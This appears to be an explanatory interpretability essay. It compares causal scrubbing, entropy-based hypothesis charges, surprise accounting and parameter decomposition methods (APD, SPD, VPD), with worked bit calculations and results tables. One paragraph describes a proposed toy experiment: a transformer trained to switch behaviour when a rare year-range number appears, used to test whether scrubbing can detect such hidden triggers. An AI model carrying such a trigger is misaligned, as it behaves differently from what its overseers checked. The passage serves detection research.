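Causal scrubbing intervenes on the network and surprise accounting penalises large hypotheses, but neither does both. A combined score would need to measure how the network performs when we intervene on it according to a hypothesis, then add the size of the hypothesis in the same units. Redwood's researchers proved a theorem that suggests one way to measure size, and a later proposal turned a similar idea into a formula. Other researchers have trained algorithms to break a network's weights into parts, with a penalty for using too many parts.

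### How random are the scrubbed inputs?

The entropy of a random choice is its average surprise, so a choice among 256 equally likely inputs has an entropy of 8 bits. After treeification, causal scrubbing can give each path through the network a different input. Chan and colleagues proved that these inputs have the highest entropy the hypothesis allows.

The hypothesis requires only that the values coming into each node of the interpretation occur together as often as they do in ordinary runs. In Redwood's three-digit network, for example, A′ and B′ are both TRUE in 36% of ordinary runs, so D′ must receive TRUE from both 36% of the time. Any digits that produce those values are allowed.

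The proof first shows that scrubbing meets this condition. D′ is TRUE on 84% of inputs. If it is TRUE on the reference input, the algorithm picks a replacement at random from that 84%, and otherwise it picks one from the remaining 16%. Overall, each input is as likely to be picked as it was before. The same is true at every later step, so the values at each node keep their usual distribution.

The proof then shows that no other way of choosing the inputs has more entropy. It works backwards from the output, one node at a time. Let x be the values going into a node, y the value coming out, and z the values on the other branches. Then

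H(x, z) = H(x) + H(y, z) − H(y) − I(x; z | y)

where H is entropy and I(x; z | y) is the information that x and z share beyond what y reveals. The condition fixes H(x) and H(y), and the previous step has already made H(y, z) as large as possible. That leaves only the last term, which can't be negative, so the entropy is highest when it is zero. Scrubbing makes it zero because it chooses x by looking only at y. Repeating this argument at every node eventually reaches the inputs. If the set of possible inputs is finite, only one distribution has this maximum entropy.

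The proof also gives a formula for the entropy:

entropy of scrubbed inputs = H(output) + sum over nodes of [H(values in) − H(value out)]

Each bracket is the amount of information a node discards. We can try the formula on ARC's Boolean circuit, in which an OR gate joins two halves that are negations of each other. The calculations for this circuit below are our own, and we again assume that the top half is TRUE on half of the 256 inputs.

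Suppose a researcher correctly claims that the halves are negations of each other. The output is always TRUE, so its entropy is 0. The OR gate receives one of two equally likely pairs of values and always outputs TRUE, so it discards 1 bit. Each half turns 8 bits of input into 1 bit, so it discards 7. The total is 0 + 1 + 7 + 7 = 15 bits. Counting the possible inputs directly gives the same answer. The top half can receive any of 256 inputs, and the bottom half can receive any of the 128 inputs for which the top half would give the same output, which makes 2¹⁵ combinations.

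The theorem makes the link to ARC's work precise. A maximum-entropy distribution contains only the relationships that the hypothesis requires, so scrubbing presumes independence everywhere else.

### A budget for reducing entropy

Chan and colleagues wanted to reward specific hypotheses but didn't know how. They tentatively suggested setting a budget for how much a hypothesis can reduce entropy. With no restrictions, the two halves of the Boolean circuit get separate inputs with a total entropy of 16 bits. The claim that the halves are negations of each other lowers this to 15, so it uses 1 bit of the budget. The hypothesis that everything matters forces both halves to use the same input, which lowers the entropy much further, so a tight enough budget would exclude it.

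A researcher could compare two unrelated hypotheses by giving both the same budget of bits and seeing which preserves more of the network's performance. But this wouldn't settle whether a better result is worth a larger budget.

Measuring entropy also makes it possible to weight swaps instead of only allowing or forbidding them. This could help with continuous quantities, for which causal scrubbing requires exact matches. Suppose a node reads a digit from 0 to 9. If the digit is 5 and the hypothesis allows only another 5, it removes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of entropy. A more lenient hypothesis might give full weight to a 5 and half weight to a 4 or a 6. The algorithm would then choose 5 half the time and each neighbour a quarter of the time, which leaves 1.5 bits of entropy, so the hypothesis removes only about 1.8 bits.

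However, the first step of the proof requires the network to receive digits in their usual proportions, and these weights would change them. Because 0 has only one neighbour, it would come up 9.2% of the time and 1 would come up 10.8%.

### Charging for shared inputs

The later proposal takes the loss after scrubbing and adds a penalty for reduced entropy. Its simplest version depends only on which paths must receive the same input, not on what the nodes mean.

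By default, each of the T paths gets its own random input from the dataset D. This assumes that the inputs to different paths are unrelated to one another and to the correct label. A researcher can then group the paths into blocks, with all the paths in a block sharing one input. One block can keep the original input.

If D contains |D| equally likely inputs, the default allows |D|ᵀ combinations, which is T × log₂|D| bits of entropy. After grouping, only the blocks with random inputs can vary. If there are m of these, the remaining entropy is m × log₂|D|. The charge is the difference:

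charge = (T − m) × log₂|D|

The total score is this penalty plus the expected loss. The penalty is zero when every path is left separate and largest when every path keeps the original input.

The Boolean circuit has two paths if we draw each half as a single node. Each restriction adds log₂ 256 = 8 bits. The table gives loss as the total surprise of all 256 outputs, so that the results are comparable with ARC's.

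| Inputs to the two halves | Charge | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random inputs | 0 | 106.25 | 106.25 bits |
| One shared random input | 8 | 0 | 8 bits |
| The original input for both | 16 | 0 | 16 bits |

As before, the circuit outputs TRUE only 75% of the time with separate inputs and every time with a shared one. Keeping the original input works equally well but adds 8 bits, because it preserves a connection to the label that doesn't matter when every label is TRUE. The hypothesis that restricts the inputs less therefore scores better, which it doesn't under causal scrubbing alone.

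### Why 8 bits doesn't beat 23

ARC's best explanation of the same circuit totals 23 bits. The two totals count different things, so the 8-bit explanation's lower total doesn't make it better.

Giving both halves the same random input just means running the circuit normally, without counting any bits for the real gates. The equivalent for a neural network would be using all the trained weights without counting any bits for them.

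ARC does the opposite. It adds no bits for the fact that both halves receive the same inputs, but it does add bits for facts about the gates. The total in the first row of the table is exactly 1 bit below ARC's total of 107.25 for an explanation that mentions only the final gate, because ARC adds 1 bit for noticing that the gate is an OR.

Counting the computation each method uses would make the comparison fairer. An estimator that passes statistics through a network of n layers might evaluate each layer only once. Scrubbing a dataset D takes roughly |D| × T × n × N layer evaluations, where N is the number of times the algorithm resamples each input. This is an overestimate, since paths can share some of the work.

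### What is a bit of loss worth?

To add the surprise accounting score to the causal scrubbing loss, we need both in the same units. A language model's loss is already a measure of surprise, so converting it to bits only requires multiplying by a constant. Squared error can't be converted so simply.

Even with a loss in bits, the result depends on how many inputs we count, as it does in surprise accounting. The proposal uses the expected loss, which is an average over inputs. By that measure, separate inputs leave only 0.415 bits of surprise, so the false claim that the halves are unrelated has a lower total than the shared input, at 0.415 bits against 8. The table gives the opposite ranking only because it adds up the surprise of 256 outputs. The shared input has the lower total once at least 20 outputs are counted.

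The same problem would affect a search for important paths in a language model. Suppose keeping one path connected to the original text lowers the average surprise by 0.001 bits per text. In a dataset of 10,000 texts, keeping the path removes 10 bits but adds log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, so the search would leave it out. With a million texts, keeping it removes 1,000 bits and adds only about 20, so the search would keep it.

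### Redrawing the circuit

The number of bits also depends on how the researcher draws the graph. If we draw the whole Boolean circuit as one node, there is only one path. Giving that path a random input adds no bits, and the output is still always TRUE, so the total falls from 8 bits to 0.

If we draw every gate separately, there are 16 paths, because each half has eight input wires. Giving all 16 the same random input now takes 15 × 8 = 120 bits, even though the experiment is the same. In this circuit, counting only the one wire each path reads brings this figure back to 8 bits. In a language model, it is harder to say which part of the text each path reads.

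This problem is worse in deep networks, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with depth. With a million possible inputs, keeping the original input on all 1,024 paths of the earlier ten-layer graph takes about 20,000 bits. The twenty-layer graph has only twice as many nodes, but keeping the original input on all its paths takes about 21 million bits.

### Charging for claims about meaning

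Most hypotheses specify what a node computes as well as which nodes matter. We can measure how many bits such a claim takes to state by counting the combinations of inputs it permits. The claim that the two halves are negations permits half of the 2¹⁶ combinations, so it takes 1 bit to state and leaves no surprise.

The 1-bit total is suspiciously low, because a researcher can reach it without noticing any pattern in the gates. It includes the restrictions that the claim places on the inputs, but not the length of the rule for grouping the inputs.

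A hypothesis that explains even less scores better. Suppose a researcher tries every combination and permits exactly those for which the circuit outputs TRUE. Three quarters of them qualify, so the hypothesis adds log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, to the combined score, and no surprise remains. This hypothesis only lists the harmless swaps, but it scores better than every explanation of how the circuit works.

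The permitted combinations are also difficult to count for a larger network. Checking every combination takes |D|ᵀ runs. A researcher could instead draw combinations at random and see what share the hypothesis permits, but for a b-bit claim only one in 2ᵇ will qualify, which is about one in a billion at 30 bits. Finding permitted combinations efficiently might require grouping similar inputs or having a language model write new ones.

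The proposal's author doubted that reduced entropy was the right measure after several failed attempts to connect it to description length. Entropy and description length can differ widely even in the Boolean circuit. Each half can keep the original input or get a random one, and if both get random inputs, these can be shared or separate. That makes five hypotheses, so specifying any one of them takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The entropy measure for the same hypotheses ranges from 0 to 16 bits.

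The proposal included an idea for an experiment but no results. A researcher would train a small transformer to output the largest number in a list, or the smallest if the list contains a number from 2028 to 2100. Lists with such a number would be rare in training. The researcher would then search for the grouping of paths with the lowest total score and check whether the scrubbed network's loss could be used to detect the rare lists.

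### Breaking up the weights

A combined score could penalize an explanation for the weights it uses, instead of leaving them out of the score. Parameter decomposition is a similar approach that splits a network's weights into parts and aims to explain each output with as few parts as possible.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) base their approach on the minimum description length principle. They argue that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, because a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers. All the weights that store this fact should form one component, which we could remove without consequences whenever the network is processing something else.

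Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains a set of components to meet three goals:

- **Faithfulness.** The components must add up to the network's actual weights.
- **Minimality.** A small number of components must be enough to reproduce the network's output on each input.
- **Simplicity.** Each component should involve few layers and have low rank. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction in the activations and writes to a single direction, so it takes far fewer numbers to describe than a full matrix.

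The first goal closes a loophole in causal scrubbing. A researcher can't replace the network with a lookup table that gives the same outputs, because the table wouldn't add up to the same weights.

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the few components that affect it most and trains them to match the original output. Braun and colleagues tested this on three toy models whose mechanisms they knew. One represents many input features in fewer dimensions, one computes more functions than it has neurons, and one spreads its computations over two layers. APD found the right mechanisms in all three, with a small error.

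The method was not practical for larger networks. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher has to guess in advance how many components an input needs. Gradients can also poorly predict what happens when a component is removed.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradients with a test closer to causal scrubbing. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A small trained function uses the activations to assign each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays as it is, and if g is 0, it can shrink by any amount or disappear. The network's output should stay the same whichever random numbers are drawn.

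Leaving out the separate term that makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights, the training objective is roughly

β₁ × (change in output) + β₃ × (sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents)

where p is a positive number. (A further term tests one layer at a time.) Without the second part, SPD could score perfectly by setting every g to 1, which is the hypothesis that everything matters. The penalty discourages this. SPD found the known mechanisms in all three of the APD toy models and in two harder ones that APD struggled with.

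The objective combines fidelity and size in one number, but the researcher chooses β₁ and β₃. Training tends to remove a subcomponent if the penalty for keeping it is larger than the harm from removing it. The ratio of the two settings controls how much accuracy training gives up for a smaller size, and the network doesn't determine what that ratio should be.

### A decomposed language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also looks for the most damaging way to shrink the subcomponents that supposedly don't matter. This resembles Redwood's idea of letting an adversary choose among the swaps that a hypothesis permits.

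The test can catch mistakes that causal scrubbing misses, such as the earlier false claim that only the first node matters in a network that adds up x, x and −x. If each node were a separate subcomponent, VPD could shrink the second to 0.2x and the third to −0.9x. This would change the output from x to 0.3x, so VPD would have to count both as important. VPD also compares the outputs on each input, which prevents cancellation.

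Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single subcomponent sometimes did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether its input was positive or negative, so they added a penalty for subcomponents that the network uses often. Ignoring a constant factor, the penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important n times in a batch is n × log₂(1 + n). A subcomponent that does two jobs, each needed 100 times, has a penalty of about 1,530. Splitting it into two subcomponents that do one job each reduces the total to about 1,332.

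VPD produced 9,972 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, about 2%, at each position in a text. Many were easy to interpret, and some spanned several attention heads. The researchers also edited a single subcomponent by hand, which changed the emoticons that the model predicts.

The reduced model was noticeably worse than the original, however:

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of training compute needed to match it |
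|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss. With only the important subcomponents, the model is no better than it was after 12% of its training. On a scale from the loss of uniform guessing (0%) to the loss of the original model (100%), the same result is 97%. This illustrates the earlier worry that a high percentage can hide the fact that a model has lost abilities that take a lot of training to acquire.

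The decomposition also did badly when an adversary searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that would damage the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones, where 0 means no change. The figure was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so some of these combinations have drastic effects.

The researchers hope to improve on this but don't think an explanation should withstand every possible attack. Subcomponents that matter only in extremely rare combinations are, strictly speaking, part of how the model works. But the researchers think they are worth leaving out, because doing so makes the description much shorter and hardly affects its predictions.

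### How short is the explanation?

Whether the decomposition is a short explanation depends on whether we count all of it or only the part needed at one position. Each subcomponent consists of two lists of numbers, with 1,536 numbers in total for an attention matrix and 3,840 for any other matrix. The 9,972 active subcomponents therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers together. The matrices they came from contain about 28 million, so the full explanation is about as large as what it explains. Any one position needs only between 0.3 and 0.8 million of the explanation's numbers.

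Chan and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They considered a neuron that handles two inputs at once by computing (cx₁ + dx₂)², when the right answer is a weighted sum of x₁² and x₂². This expands to c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂. A researcher can explain the first two terms and treat the third as interference, which is reasonable, but the explanation then has more parts than the neuron. They expected such explanations to generally be as large as a version of the network in which each part had only one job.

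Listing which subcomponents matter at each position also takes bits. If every set of 205 were equally likely, specifying one set from the 9,972 subcomponents would take about 1,440 bits. Stating the next token takes less than 16 bits, because the model's vocabulary has only 50,277 tokens. The explanation would therefore fail immediately under a score that counted the bits for the list at every position.

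VPD avoids the list by using a trained transformer to predict which subcomponents matter. But the training objective doesn't penalize the number of parameters in this transformer, so, as with surprise accounting, part of the method can contain information that isn't counted.

| Method | How it tests fidelity | What it penalises | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing with an entropy charge | Loss after resampling inputs | Restrictions on the inputs | No results reported |
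| APD | Output using the top few components | Rank of the components in use | Toy models |
| SPD | Output after random shrinking | Total importance | Toy models |
| VPD | Output after random and adversarial shrinking | Total importance and frequent use | A 67-million-parameter language model |

Parameter decomposition comes closer to a usable combined score than scrubbing with an entropy penalty, because researchers can use it as a training objective and it has worked on a small language model. But it scores only which parts of the weights matter. The objective doesn't include a researcher's account of what a subcomponent does, so a false account wouldn't change the score. Causal scrubbing tests such accounts, at least indirectly.

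VPD also uses description length more directly in an optional step that groups subcomponents into larger components. The researcher sets a number, α, that balances how many groups there are against how complex each one is. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully, and they rarely needed the groups because most subcomponents made sense individually. The step looks only for subcomponents that are important at the same position, so it could miss the connection between the query and key of an induction head, which may be important at different positions.

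A future version might let the user choose the level of detail. The trained function would predict how much dropping each subcomponent reduces accuracy, instead of giving one importance value. The same decomposition could then provide either a short, rough account of the model or a long, accurate one.

Choosing between those accounts automatically requires a fixed rule for weighing an explanation's size against its accuracy, such as the Bayesian information criterion. For a subcomponent with 1,536 numbers and a sample of a million tokens, the criterion adds a penalty of (1,536/2) × log₂ 1,000,000, or about 15,300 bits, so the subcomponent is worth keeping only if it lowers the average surprise by more than 0.015 bits per token. With a billion tokens, the threshold falls to about 0.00002 bits. The criterion is only a rough guide here because it was designed for fitting models to data, and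 the amount of detail in the best explanation still depends on the number of inputs.
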